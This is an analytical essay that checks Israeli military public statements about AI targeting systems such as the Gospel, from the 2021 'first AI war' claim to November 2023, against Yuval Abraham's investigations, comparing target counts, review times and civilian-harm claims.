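# The Israeli military's public claims about AI targeting, and their use in Yuval Abraham's reporting

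## The 2021 claim of a first AI war

Between 2021 and November 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and several of its senior officers said publicly that artificial intelligence was helping them produce bombing targets in Gaza far faster than before. The journalist Yuval Abraham later quoted some of these statements in two investigations of how Israel chose its targets in the war that began in October 2023. In 2024 the IDF denied important parts of his reporting. Whether the denials conflict with the earlier claims depends on what the officers had claimed. An early and often repeated claim dates from May 2021, when an Israeli newspaper reported that the military was calling its latest campaign in Gaza the first AI war.

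Abraham is a Jerusalem-based journalist and filmmaker who co-directed the Oscar-winning documentary *No Other Land*. Since 2019 he has written for +972 Magazine, in English, and Local Call, in Hebrew, which publish his investigations jointly. In *‘A mass assassination factory’* (30 November 2023), he drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence to report that a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) was generating targets almost automatically, including private homes. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), he reported that another AI system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight.

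Abraham's military sources are anonymous. In a later interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he said that when he has only testimony, he wants at least three sources for a claim, and often four or five. He also said that the purpose of the work is to expose war crimes. Readers cannot question his sources and may discount his reporting because of that aim, so his argument relies a good deal on the IDF's own public statements.

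### The target bank and the targets directorate

Intelligence staff prepare a file on each target, which may be a launcher, a tunnel, a building or a person. According to Abraham's sources, the file includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack would probably kill. The collection of these prepared targets is called the target bank. Ahronheim reported in *The AI game changer* (July 2021) that the IDF's Northern Command had thousands of targets ready for attack, including headquarters and weapons storehouses, and that its bank was 20 times larger than in 2006.

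Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, writes in RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* that in earlier conflicts in Gaza the Israeli Air Force would hit every target it knew of within a few weeks and then have none left. Israel announced a targets directorate in 2019 to fix this. Hundreds of soldiers and analysts were to build up a bank of targets before a war started, using drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources and data on how people move. Intelligence officers who had served in the earlier operations gave Abraham a similar account. They said that in 2014, after three weeks of attacking 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force had nothing of military value left to bomb.

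So the directorate was founded to produce more targets, or at least enough to sustain a long campaign. Making bombing more selective was not its founding purpose, although officers later claimed that benefit too. The 2021 campaign was the IDF's first chance to tell the public that the directorate had succeeded.

### What the Jerusalem Post reported

The IDF's 11-day campaign against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which it called Operation Guardian of the Walls, ended on 21 May 2021. Later that month, the military reporter Anna Ahronheim published *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* in The Jerusalem Post, and the phrase "first AI war" spread from there. Her main source was a senior officer in the IDF's Intelligence Corps, whom she quoted anonymously.

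Ahronheim named three systems and credited them to soldiers of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit. The "Alchemist" used machine learning to warn troops in the field of possible attacks, and commanders read its alerts on a tablet. The "Gospel" recommended targets. She gave no details about the third, "Depth of Wisdom". *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023), a survey of Israeli defence AI, still listed it as classified. The survey also differed from Ahronheim on the Alchemist's basic function, describing it as a tool for detecting targets visually in real time.

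In Ahronheim's account, targeting began with a platform that the IDF had built in the years before the fighting to bring together all its data on armed groups in Gaza. The platform combined intercepted signals, imagery, reports from human sources and geographical data. The Gospel used AI to generate recommendations, which went to soldiers in the research division of Military Intelligence. The soldiers used them to produce what the IDF calls quality targets, which they then passed to the air force to strike.

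This early account of the Gospel already placed people between the software and the bombing. The IDF had described the system as a source of recommendations two and a half years before Abraham's first report, so it did not invent the human researcher as an answer to him. The description also fits fairly well with Sylvia's guess. He doubts that any military would trust an AI to build a complete target, and thinks it likelier that software finds patterns in the data while people create the target.

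But Ahronheim did not report how long researchers spent on each recommendation or how many they rejected. Her description would fit a researcher who studied a recommendation for a day or one who glanced at it for a minute, and Abraham's sources later spoke about that difference.

Other technology in the article had little to do with the Gospel. Unit 9900, which works with satellite imagery, could automatically detect changes in the terrain, and its soldiers used such imagery to find 14 rocket launchers next to a school. The IDF had also mapped the "Metro", Hamas's tunnel network, by fusing many kinds of intelligence with what Ahronheim called Big Data. The senior officer's explanation of that success began with "years of work, out-of-the-box thinking". Ahronheim also described the strike that killed Bassem Issa, Hamas's brigade commander for Gaza City, in a tunnel under a high-rise. By her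 account, it caused no civilian casualties. She did not say what part, if any, AI had played in finding him. Readers who accept the headline will probably credit AI with all of this.

### The claimed results

The senior officer's central claim was that a new "multidisciplinary center" was producing hundreds of targets relevant to the fighting as it developed, which allowed the military "to continue to fight as long as it needs to". The officer did not name the center, but the description matches the targets directorate. Ahronheim added that the IDF had gathered thousands of targets in Gaza over the previous two years, and hundreds more in real time during the campaign, including launchers aimed at Tel Aviv and Jerusalem, so most of the targets predated the campaign. She also reported that the military believed AI had helped to shorten the fighting.

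Abraham's November 2023 report includes figures that can be compared with these claims. The first three columns below are +972 Magazine's totals for Israel's operations in Gaza, and the last is calculated from them by division.

| Operation | Days | Targets attacked | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead (2008) | 22 | 3,400 | about 155 |
| Pillar of Defense (2012) | 8 | about 1,500 | about 188 |
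| Protective Edge (2014) | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | about 103 to 122 |
| Guardian of the Walls (2021) | 11 | 1,500 | about 136 |

The supposed first AI war was not unusually intense by this measure. It also lasted longer than the 2012 campaign, which Israel fought without the new systems. The belief that AI shortened the fighting may still be right, since a campaign's length depends on much besides targeting, but Ahronheim gave no evidence for it beyond the military's word.

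The figures are weaker evidence against the claim about supply, because an air force can attack at the old rate and still have more targets available than before. The evidence against that claim is testimony from Abraham's sources, who said that the target bank ran out in 2021 as well, after 10 days. This is hard to reconcile with an officer's promise of "more and more new targets" for as long as the army needed them. The two accounts may both be true, because the sources spoke of targets *of military value*, and the directorate could have kept producing files after its own staff stopped believing that the targets were worth bombing. Neither side gave enough detail to settle the question.

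The military also boasted of its precision, and Ahronheim wrote that it had relied on intelligence for strikes that would limit civilian deaths. She cited the Hamas-run Health Ministry's count of at least 243 Palestinians dead, including 66 children and teenagers. She put the number of fighters among the dead at more than 150 in one passage and, citing the IDF, at more than 100 in another. Because that number was so uncertain, readers could not work out from her article how precise the campaign had been or what AI had contributed to its precision.

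### Whose phrase it was

The claim of a "first AI war" reached the public in three versions of differing strength. The headline called the operation "the world's first AI war". Ahronheim's opening sentence left out "the world's" and attributed the label to the Israeli military, which she wrote "is calling" the operation the first artificial-intelligence war. The Jerusalem Post then quoted the officer: "For the first time, artificial intelligence was a key component and power multiplier." The officer described the campaign as "first-of-its-kind" *for the IDF*.

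The officer's claim is by far the narrowest. The officer compared the IDF only with its own past and described AI as one important component among others. The claim could therefore be true even if another army had done the same thing earlier, or if no other army had noticed any change in the nature of war.

Someone in the military may well have called the operation the first AI war, perhaps in a briefing. Ahronheim repeated the attribution that July, writing in *The AI game changer* that the IDF had "called" it that. But neither of her articles attributed the phrase to a named speaker or a document. When the Jerusalem Post recalled the claim in September 2025, the supporting quotation was again the officer's remark about a first "for the IDF". It is safest to say that a newspaper attributed the phrase to the military, and that the one officer it quoted made a more modest claim. The evidence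 doesn't quite support writing that "the IDF declared the first AI war".

By 2025 the label had begun to be applied to later wars. That September article was prompted by a former senior IDF officer's statement that the *current* war, in Gaza, Lebanon, Yemen and Iran, was the world's first AI war. In 2026 Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* suggested that the campaign against Iran "may be the first real AI war". There is no agreed threshold of AI use for calling a war an AI war, so the label can be applied again to each new campaign that uses better software.

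### Antebi's assessment

Liran Antebi, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies and a reserve major in the air force, was among the first to examine the label at length. In *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?* (2022), she called it a "nickname" that the operation had earned and asked what the new technology had really contributed to the IDF's success. That is a better question than whether the war was the first of its kind. She considered AI alongside air defence, drones and the digital equipment of ground forces, and proposed to examine failures as well as successes. Her approach also shows that the nickname covers more than targeting. Iron Dome, which by her account intercepted 90 percent of the rockets fired at populated areas, was as much a part of the war's technology as the Gospel, but it plays no part in choosing whom or what to bomb in Gaza.

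In a survey a year later, Inbar Dolinko and Antebi wrote that AI had improved targeting in real time, reduced collateral damage and increased efficiency. Their most specific evidence was that the IDF produced 200 "high-quality" targets in the twelve days of the operation (Antebi counts both the first and last day), a number that had once taken it almost a year. The air force attacked half of them.

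If the count is right, it supports the officer's claim that production had sped up a great deal, but it also limits how far the phrase "first AI war" can be taken. The IDF attacked about 1,500 targets in all, and only about 100 of them, half of the 200, were new high-quality targets, or roughly one in fifteen. The rest presumably came from the bank or were of a lesser grade. AI may have helped to find many of those too, since the IDF had been filling the bank for two years, but Dolinko and Antebi did not say how many. They also did not define "high-quality". Over twelve days, 200 targets is about 17 a day, far below the 100 a day that Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff in 2021, later claimed for the same campaign.

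The count is also not an independent check on the IDF. When Antebi repeated it at a conference in 2025, she said the IDF had "revealed" it, according to Calcalist's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*. Her work shows that a well-informed specialist with military ties found the claim of faster production credible, but it does not show that anyone outside the military had counted the targets or compared the Gospel's recommendations with the targets people found unaided.

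### How the phrase reached the later reporting

The Guardian expressed much the same reservation on 1 December 2023, in an article that accompanied Abraham's first investigation. It described the "first AI war" of 2021 as one of the IDF's "bold but unverifiable claims" about new technology. That description of the label is fair, though a little harsh on the officer, whose narrower statement about the IDF's own practice was at least plausible.

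Readers who saw the two articles together could easily think the phrase was Abraham's. The English text of his own report, published the day before, makes its case about 2021 without it. His Lavender article opens with another text from 2021, a book on human-machine teams whose pseudonymous author he identified as the commander of Unit 8200. For the 2021 campaign, he had an on-the-record interview in which Kochavi described the targets directorate and gave a figure for its output, which was more useful than a slogan from an unnamed source.

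## What commanders said about target production before October 2023

Between 2021 and the summer of 2023, four senior Israeli officers described how the military was speeding up its production of targets, or how it should. One wrote under a pen name, one lectured at a university while still serving, one briefed a newspaper, and one had already retired. They agreed that the military used to have too few targets and that AI could change this, but the numbers they gave are hard to reconcile.

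### The book by "Brigadier General Y.S."

*The Human-Machine Team* came out in English in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." In 2024 Abraham wrote that five sources in Unit 8200 had confirmed that Y.S. was the unit's commander, as Haaretz had also reported. The commander, Yossi Sariel, had championed the development of the Gospel, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted. But the book was his own project, not a statement of IDF policy.

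He argued that however many people an army assigns to the work during a war, "you still cannot produce enough targets per day", because people cannot process so much information. He called this a "human bottleneck" and said it affected both the search for new targets and the "decision-making to approve the targets". His solution was a "target machine" that would process huge amounts of data and propose thousands of targets during a war.

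The machine would rate people by features that known militants tend to share. Sariel's examples included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He wanted as many kinds of data as possible, including photographs, phone contacts and social media connections. Humans would choose the features at first, and in time the machine would find new ones itself.

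A single feature, such as changing phones often, is weak evidence that someone is a militant. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all militants change phones every few months and only 5 percent of other people do. Abraham gives Gaza's population as 2.3 million and Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership as about 30,000. The feature would then pick out 15,000 militants and about 113,500 other people. A machine can do better by combining many features, if they don't all measure the same thing. War makes this harder because habits that once distinguished militants may become common. An intelligence source told Abraham that in wartime Palestinians "change phones all the time".

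Sariel insisted that people would still decide whether to attack. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that human approval was a bottleneck, which could only be removed if people decided faster or more people made the decisions. He wrote of "tens of thousands of targets", and at half an hour each, even 10,000 would take 5,000 hours of officers' time. The machine could save some of that time by presenting the evidence clearly, but a commander in a hurry could also save it by asking officers to review less evidence.

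The book is good evidence of what a very senior intelligence officer wanted in 2021, but not of what the army had built by then. The later statements are more useful for that.

### Col. Yoav's lecture

In February 2023 the commander of Unit 8200's data science and AI center, known publicly only as Col. Yoav, spoke at Tel Aviv University's AI Week. At least three Israeli outlets covered the talk at the time, though Abraham, who later obtained footage and slides, called it a private lecture. Yoav's account carries more weight than the book because he was a serving commander describing a tool his own unit had used.

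In Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he describes a system that finds "dangerous people" by starting from a list of people whom intelligence has already incriminated. He said it took seconds to do what had once taken weeks and hundreds of investigators. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* gave the steps:

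1. The unit takes a group of known people and works out their close circle of personal connections.
2. It calculates the relevant features.
3. It ranks the results and sets a threshold.
4. Intelligence officers give feedback, which the unit uses to improve the algorithm.
5. Other, classified platforms locate the targets.

Abraham is probably right that the system searched the population for people who resembled known militants. The first step in the Jerusalem Post's account reaches beyond the original group, and the slides he obtained show the machine rating other Palestinians by their similarity to known operatives. Ynetnews instead reported that the software had picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". A tool that only sorted existing suspects would be a good deal less worrying.

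A system like this ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, and someone has to set the threshold for treating them as targets. If commanders lower it, they get more targets without learning anything new about anyone, and the people added are ranked as less likely to be militants. The number of targets therefore depends partly on how many the system's users want, which matters for every later claim about numbers.

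Yoav said that in May 2021 the system had identified Hamas missile squad commanders. The Jerusalem Post gave a more cautious version, in which the system had identified at least one missile commander and one target from the anti-tank units. Yoav also said that the new methods "helped produce 200 new target assets" in ten days, which he compared to almost a year's work. This appears to be the count that Dolinko and Antebi published that year, with the same comparison.

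He was unusually frank about the software's problems. He said that in wartime the platforms "go crazy with a lot of edge cases", and that his unit had updated its systems 150 times in the ten days. The updates may reflect diligent engineering, but they also mean that officers were relying on tools that changed about fifteen times a day, which leaves little time to test each change.

Yoav said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions" and that his unit put a lot of ethical emphasis on this. Setting the threshold and approving a strike are both such decisions. Like the assurance about the Gospel in 2021, his statement does not show how closely an officer looked at each case.

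### The target bank's commander

Two months later the IDF let the reporter Yonah Jeremy Bob visit the headquarters of its target bank. He described the visit in *Inside the IDF's Intelligence Target Bank Headquarters*, which The Jerusalem Post published on 13 April 2023. The newspaper later identified the commander he met as Col. "S." The visit was an official briefing, and the IDF could choose what to show him.

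According to Abraham's later paraphrase, the official in charge of the bank said that AI now allowed the military, for the first time, to generate new targets faster than it attacked them. Bob's article contains a related claim, that the IDF could double the number of targets in the bank during a conflict with Gaza or Lebanon. The two claims may not be equivalent. For example, a bank might hold 1,000 targets at the start of a war in which the air force attacks 1,500. If the bank holds 2,000 at the end, the staff must have produced 2,500 new targets, more than the air force attacked. But if doubling means only that 2,000 targets passed through the bank in total, the staff produced 1,000, fewer than the air force attacked. The Jerusalem Post wrote in July that the IDF could double the bank "instead of running out of targets", which is true in both cases.

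Either way, this was a claim about capacity. The IDF had not yet fought a long war with the new directorate.

Bob also reported that the IDF could confirm a new target in three minutes, down from 24 hours. The staff were 24 or 25 years old on average and had completed a three-month course in targeting. In July, Col. Uri of the IDF's Information Technology Division told Bloomberg that its AI platforms had cut hours of work to minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review". The Jerusalem Post repeated this description. Uri also said he could be satisfied with tracing the critical parts of a process even if he could not explain what every "neuron" in the software was doing.

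These remarks are relevant to what Abraham's sources later said about hurried checks, because the IDF's own officers were already measuring confirmation and review in minutes. They do not show that the checks were careless. Three minutes may be plenty to confirm that a rocket launcher is still where a drone photographed it, but it seems very little for deciding whether a man belongs to an armed group. Neither officer distinguished between these tasks.

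The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023) looked back on the spring visit and gave figures for the unit's routine work. Before 2019 the unit found and approved 10 targets in ten days, and since then about 100 in the same time. In peacetime, a target in the bank was usually a command center, a lookout post or a place for making or storing weapons. The new capacity also let the unit follow up leads that nobody would have pursued before, such as a vague report of a low-ranking Hamas member near a small "green and orange wall". Some of the tenfold increase may therefore be targets that the IDF once thought not worth the effort.

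### Kochavi's interview

Kochavi was the only one of the four to speak under his full name. He had stepped down as chief of staff in January 2023 and was a private citizen when he gave his interview to Ynet, which The Jewish Press (2024) dates to 30 June 2023. Most of the interview concerns the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, and the passage on targets comes near the end.

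In *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, Ynetnews' own English version, Kochavi describes the targets directorate as a unit of hundreds of officers and soldiers "powered by AI capabilities". He says that after it began work in May 2021, it generated 100 new targets every day, whereas in the past "we would produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year". He also recalls a senior general who told him that AI doesn't win wars. After the campaign, Kochavi asked him, "So, what were you saying?" Kochavi offered the figures as an illustration, while enjoying having won an argument.

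English translations of the passage differ. In +972 Magazine's version, Kochavi says "there were times in Gaza" when the army created 50 targets a year, which makes 50 the figure for a slow period. Ynetnews omits this qualification and presents 50 as the normal rate. However, Ynetnews includes his statement that the IDF attacked 50 percent of the new targets, as does The Guardian's December 2023 article. +972's quotation stops just before that statement, and without it a reader could suppose that the air force bombed every target the directorate produced.

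When Kochavi speaks of a "machine" that produced 100 targets in a day, he probably means the whole directorate rather than a computer working alone. In both translations, he has just described the directorate and its hundreds of staff, and +972's version reads "a machine that, with the help of AI, processes a lot of data". Kochavi gave no estimate of how many targets the directorate's staff would have found without the software.

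### What the figures add up to

At 100 targets a day, the directorate would have produced 1,100 over the 11-day campaign. This is an upper estimate, since Kochavi counted from when the machine was activated and may not have meant the first day. Half of 1,100 is 550, a little over a third of the roughly 1,500 targets the IDF attacked.

The 550 are consistent with the "hundreds" of targets that Ahronheim's military source credited to the new center in 2021. The full 1,100 are less consistent with that description, though an officer speaking loosely might have called them hundreds too. Yoav's 200 are harder to reconcile with Kochavi's rate. Yoav may have counted only targets that Unit 8200's own tools helped to find, leaving out the directorate's other work, or applied a stricter standard. No published breakdown shows how the two numbers relate.

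Kochavi's figures also conflict with any suggestion that the IDF produced targets faster than it attacked them in 2021. The air force attacked about 136 targets a day while the directorate added 100, so the target bank would have shrunk by about 400 over the campaign. If the target bank's commander was right in 2023, he was describing an improvement since 2021 or something the IDF expected to manage in the next war.

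The officers' claims about speed differ even more widely. While still in office, Kochavi had made a far more modest claim, telling an intelligence conference that the army now produced a year's worth of targets "in a month or two, depending on the arena" (JNS, *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’*, 2022). The last column below is calculated from the officers' figures.

| Statement | Earlier rate | Later rate | Increase |
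|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi's speech, 2022 | a year's targets in a year | the same in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
| Target bank visit, spring 2023 | 10 in ten days | about 100 in ten days | 10 times |
| Col. Yoav, February 2023 | 200 in almost a year | 200 in ten days | about 35 times |
| Kochavi's interview, June 2023 | 50 a year | 100 a day | 730 times |

The two smallest figures compare one period of routine work with another, and they agree well. Yoav and the retired Kochavi both compared a year of routine work with days of war, and Kochavi seems to have chosen an especially slow year. The number of new targets would jump during a war even without computers, because armed groups reveal themselves by firing rockets and intelligence staff work around the clock. In quiet times, the groups stay hidden and the army has little reason to hurry.

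In 2014, before the directorate existed, the air force attacked at least 5,266 targets in Gaza. At 50 a year, the IDF would have needed more than a century to prepare them, so it must have been finding targets much faster, either between the wars or during the fighting. A fair test of the new system would compare the number of new targets found per day in 2014 and in 2021, but none of the four officers gave the 2014 number.

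The commanders also did not give an error rate. Officials told The Jerusalem Post in July 2023 that AI had radically reduced mistakes, and the newspaper pointed to recent operations in which few civilians had died. But civilian deaths depend on the choice of bomb, the hour of the attack and who is nearby, as well as on whether the target was correct. A count of 100 targets a day would include any mistaken ones, so it does not show how accurate the targeting was.

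It is unclear what Kochavi included in his figure of 100 targets a day. A launcher in a field and a junior militant's home would each count as one, and he may also have counted unapproved software recommendations. According to the Washington Post, a recommendation from the Gospel enters the target bank only after an analyst vets it and a senior officer adds it. If Kochavi's 100 had passed those checks, the air force did not attack half of them for some other reason, such as a shortage of aircraft or the risk to civilians. If they had not, analysts may have rejected some of the half that were not attacked.

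## The November 2023 statements on the Gospel and Abraham's first report

In the fourth week of the war that began on 7 October 2023, the IDF told the public that it was using the Gospel to find targets in Gaza. Officers had previously talked about an 11-day campaign or about what the targets directorate could do in a future war, but the IDF was now describing a system in use in a bombing campaign that had already hit more than 12,000 targets. Four weeks later, Abraham relied on that description for part of his first investigation.

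### The statement of 2 November

The IDF published a short statement on its website on 2 November. It said, in +972 Magazine's English version, that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" by improving intelligence material to suit operational needs. The IDF also quoted an unnamed senior intelligence official, who said that the strikes caused great damage to the enemy "and minimal damage to non-combatants". The official added that Hamas operatives were not immune, no matter where they hid.

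The IDF also described a role for people, with the stated goal of a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. This could mean that an analyst identifies the target separately before every strike, and the attack goes ahead only if the analyst and the machine agree. RUSI's Noah Sylvia read it roughly this way. It could also be an engineering goal, with developers adjusting the software until it recommends what an analyst would have chosen. In that case the IDF was promising nothing about any particular strike. Sylvia noted that the IDF did not explain what happens when the machine and the analyst disagree.

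A match is also reassuring only if the analyst reaches a conclusion before seeing the machine's recommendation. An analyst who approves a recommendation after reading it has produced a complete match, so a unit could reach 100 percent agreement because its software was excellent or because its analysts had stopped questioning its recommendations.

The IDF was publicising the directorate widely that week. Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, which ran with the IDF's own footage of strikes, describes a sensor detecting a Hamas squad as it prepares to fire an anti-tank missile at Israeli soldiers. Within six minutes, the target bank's staff bring in more intelligence and a jet gets the order to attack. Few people would want that process to be slower, but the argument for haste is much weaker for the targets Abraham was mostly interested in, the houses where suspected militants live with their families.

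### How Abraham used the statement

Abraham's argument starts with the IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) of 10 November, which reported over 15,000 targets struck in Gaza. That is about 429 a day over 35 days, roughly three times the 2021 rate. His sources had told him that the air force ran out of worthwhile targets in 2014 and 2021, when it was striking at a much slower pace, so he asked why the army had not run out this time, after nearly two months.

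Abraham wrote that "the answer may lie" in the statement of 2 November. He quoted its passages about automatic tools and minimal damage, followed by his sources' descriptions of the Gospel. He then cited Kochavi's recollection of 100 new targets a day in 2021, followed by testimony from someone who had worked in the targets directorate. This order helps his case because readers already know, before they reach much of the anonymous testimony, that the IDF itself had advertised a fast, automated process.

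Abraham did not quote the IDF's sentence about a complete match. The omission is not very serious, since one of his sources said a human eye "will go over the targets before each attack". But he should have included the IDF's description of the check alongside the source's, if only so that readers could compare them.

The official statements establish that the Gospel exists, that the IDF was using it in this war and that speed was one of its purposes. For his more serious claims, Abraham relied on his seven anonymous sources. A former intelligence officer said that the person checking a target "need not spend a lot of time" on it, and that the emphasis was on quantity. The source from the directorate said that staff worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target and believed that their superiors judged them by how many they produced. Sources also said that the Gospel recommended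 attacks on the private homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Because senior commanders go into the tunnels when a war starts, many of the people the army can find at home are junior.

Some of these witnesses were closer than others to the events of that autumn. Abraham said in Democracy Now!'s *Mass Assassination Factory*, an interview broadcast the day after his report, that all seven had taken part in bombing campaigns against Gaza, but some had done so in 2014, 2021 or 2022. The security official who said that the army could now mark the home of any Hamas operative, whatever his rank, prefaced the claim with "To my understanding". He had attacked targets in earlier operations, when junior members' homes were not routine targets, and was partly inferring what had changed. Abraham told the programme that his own knowledge was "partial". He also said that military censors had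 vetted everything he published, though censors check stories for security risks rather than accuracy.

+972 Magazine printed the IDF Spokesperson's reply. The IDF said that it was committed to international law, attacked military targets and not civilians, and worked to reduce civilian harm as much as possible. It said that it gave warnings in various ways, including more than 25,000 live phone conversations, and that Hamas used civilians as human shields and fought from hospitals, mosques and schools. It did not answer questions about specific attacks. In the reply as printed, the IDF also did not mention the Gospel or dispute the sources' accounts of hurried checks and pressure for numbers, subjects it addressed only in 2024.

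*Beyond The Headlines* (2024), a scholarly commentary on the IDF's military AI, objects that talk of a "data-driven factory" for "mass assassinations" rests partly on misunderstandings of how a military works. The objection has some merit, since a recommendation has to go through several people before it becomes an air strike. But Abraham got the image from insiders. A former intelligence officer gave him the phrase "mass assassination factory", and the source from the directorate independently compared the work there to a factory.

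### The figures for early November

The number 12,000 appeared in three senses. On 2 November the IDF's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said the army had *attacked* more than 12,000 targets, according to a dpa report in Ghana News Agency's *Israel says it has hit more than 12,000 targets in Gaza*. The Guardian later wrote that the targets directorate had *identified* more than 12,000. On Democracy Now!, Abraham said the directorate had *created* 12,000 during the war. One Ynetnews article used two of these senses, with "identified" in the headline and "striking" in the text.

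Hagari's version is the best supported. It fits the IDF's running total, which stood at about 11,000 on 1 November and passed 15,000 on 10 November. It also leaves open how many of the targets were new, a number on which the accounts differ by a factor of ten. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, counting 27 days of war up to 2 November.

| Account | What it reported | New targets implied |
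|---|---|---|
| The Times of Israel | 1,200 new targets during the ground offensive | about 1,200 |
| Ynetnews | an average of 150 targets a day | about 4,050 |
| Ynetnews | a list that had tripled, if it reached 12,000 | about 8,000 |
| The Jerusalem Post | 90 percent generated in real time, if this applies to all 11,000 struck | about 9,900 |
| Democracy Now! | 12,000 created during the war | 12,000 |

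Ynetnews' figures are inconsistent. If the directorate tripled its list by adding 4,050 targets, it began with about 2,000 and ended with about 6,000, half the 12,000 the army had struck. To reach 12,000 by tripling, it would have had to begin with 4,000 and add nearly 300 a day, twice the average Ynetnews gave. The Jerusalem Post's 90 percent is easier to explain, because the official who briefed the newspaper may have been talking only about the ground invasion, then less than a week old, when troops were running into ambushes and calling for strikes.

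The lowest figure, about 1,200 targets, has the most official support. The Times of Israel's *IDF says it's using AI* attributed it to the Military Intelligence Directorate and listed it separately from the 12,000 targets struck. DefenseMirror's *Over 12,000 Targets in Gaza Attacked* quoted the IDF as saying that these targets "have been criminalized during the fighting". "Criminalized" is probably a literal translation of the Hebrew for incriminating someone, and "the fighting" could mean the whole war or only the ground offensive.

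A later count is in the same range. According to the IDF's *32,000 Air Targets Struck* (2024), the target center had marked just over 3,600 new targets as potential threats during the war by 2 April 2024. If the IDF was counting the same thing as in November, the center marked about 1,200 in the first four weeks and 2,400 in the next five months. The total would equal about a ninth of the 32,000 targets the air force had struck. But "potential threats" may be a narrower category than targets in general.

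Several thousand old targets and 1,200 new ones would still not add up to 12,000 unless "several thousand" meant more than ten thousand. Some of the rest may never have passed through the directorate, because infantry were guiding strikes themselves. The IDF may also have counted repeated attacks on one site separately. It did not explain in any of these statements how it counted.

These differences affect Abraham's explanation of why the army did not run out of targets. If the directorate produced 12,000 targets in the war, the Gospel could well be the main reason. If it produced 1,200, the system's wartime output explains only a small part of the bombing, although the software may have helped to fill the target bank in the years before the war. His statement on Democracy Now! that the army was creating targets faster than it could bomb them is also doubtful, because by Ynetnews' average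 the army was striking targets about three times as fast as the directorate produced them.

Later reporting supports the direction of his inference. According to the Washington Post investigation in the NZ Herald, the target bank ran low after the first bombardment and the IDF turned to the Gospel, which could quickly generate "hundreds of additional targets". But that number fits the lower counts better than the higher ones.

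### From fast production to heavy bombing

After a target file is produced, commanders still decide which people and buildings they are willing to bomb and how many civilians they are willing to kill. A change in either decision can raise the number of strikes without any new software. Abraham gives these decisions due weight. The opening sentence of his report lists the wider permission to bomb non-military targets and the looser limits on civilian casualties before it mentions AI. On Democracy Now! he attributed the devastation to "a particular Israeli war policy" that AI was increasingly helping.

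The first days of the war show how much policy could raise the number of strikes without AI. The IDF Spokesperson said that it had struck 2,687 targets in five days, about 537 a day, and that 1,329 of them were "power targets". Abraham's sources use this term for high-rises, universities, banks and government offices, which they say the army attacks mainly so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas. Israel struck nine power targets in the whole 2021 campaign. The IDF does not need AI to find high-rises, and a former intelligence official told Abraham that every building in Gaza has some connection with Hamas, so anyone who wants a reason to attack a high-rise can find one. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, said that all the attacks had legitimate military targets.

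The limit on civilian deaths works in a similar way. One source said that when the general directive is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may attack any target whose file predicts five civilian deaths or fewer. If commanders raised the limit to 20, officers could immediately attack targets with predictions between six and 20 as well. An air force that had run out of targets under the old limit would have plenty again.

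Officers said openly that their approach had changed. Abraham quotes Hagari as saying on 9 October that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Tishler told reporters that the air force had attacked entire neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner". He also said that it no longer fired small warning shots at roofs "where there is an enemy". Just Security, a website on law and national security, adds that Israel used bombs with unusually large blast radii, and that US intelligence assessed that nearly half of its munitions were unguided. These statements and weapons are hard to reconcile with the promise of minimal damage to non-combatants. By 23 November, according to Gaza's Government Media Office, which is under Hamas, Israel had killed 14,800 people, about 10,000 of them women and children. Those deaths cannot be divided between strikes that the Gospel recommended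 and other strikes, so they are weak evidence of the system's own accuracy.

AI probably mattered most in combination with the looser rules. Israel estimated that Hamas had 30,000 members. At one home each, that would be enough targets for 70 days of bombing at that autumn's rate. But permission to attack those homes is of limited use if the army doesn't know where they are, and finding them by hand would take an enormous amount of work. One source said that the Gospel processed data that "tens of thousands of intelligence officers could not process". If so, the Gospel made a very permissive policy practical. There is better evidence for this than for the stronger claim that AI caused the bombing.

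### RUSI's doubts and their revision

In his first commentary for RUSI, written after the early reports on the Gospel, Sylvia doubted that any military would let an AI build a complete target. The software would have to take in data in many formats, judge how relevant and reliable each item was, combine it all with existing records and, by some accounts, estimate civilian deaths. It also reportedly gave no reasons for its choices. Sylvia expected commanders to want several people to cross-check each target, which would use up some of the time the software saved. Abraham's sources, however, had already said that the checks were short.

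Sylvia did not think a smaller role for AI excused anyone. Israel had dense surveillance of Gaza, precision weapons of many sizes and military lawyers who, he wrote, had to sign off on every target. He concluded that people had approved every strike fully aware of what it would probably do.

Nearly nine months into the war, he returned to the subject in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. He wrote that reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions. Given the number of targets struck, he now thought it more likely that people were not fully creating each target, or at least not analysing each one thoroughly. He also now thought it improbable that lawyers had rigorously reviewed every strike, and said their advice might have amounted to confirming that the predicted deaths were within an accepted limit. He now concluded that the IDF had used AI "to expand and expedite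 its target cycle" instead of refining it. He still blamed human choices for the failures, and he warned that outsiders could not settle the facts without access to the IDF's systems.

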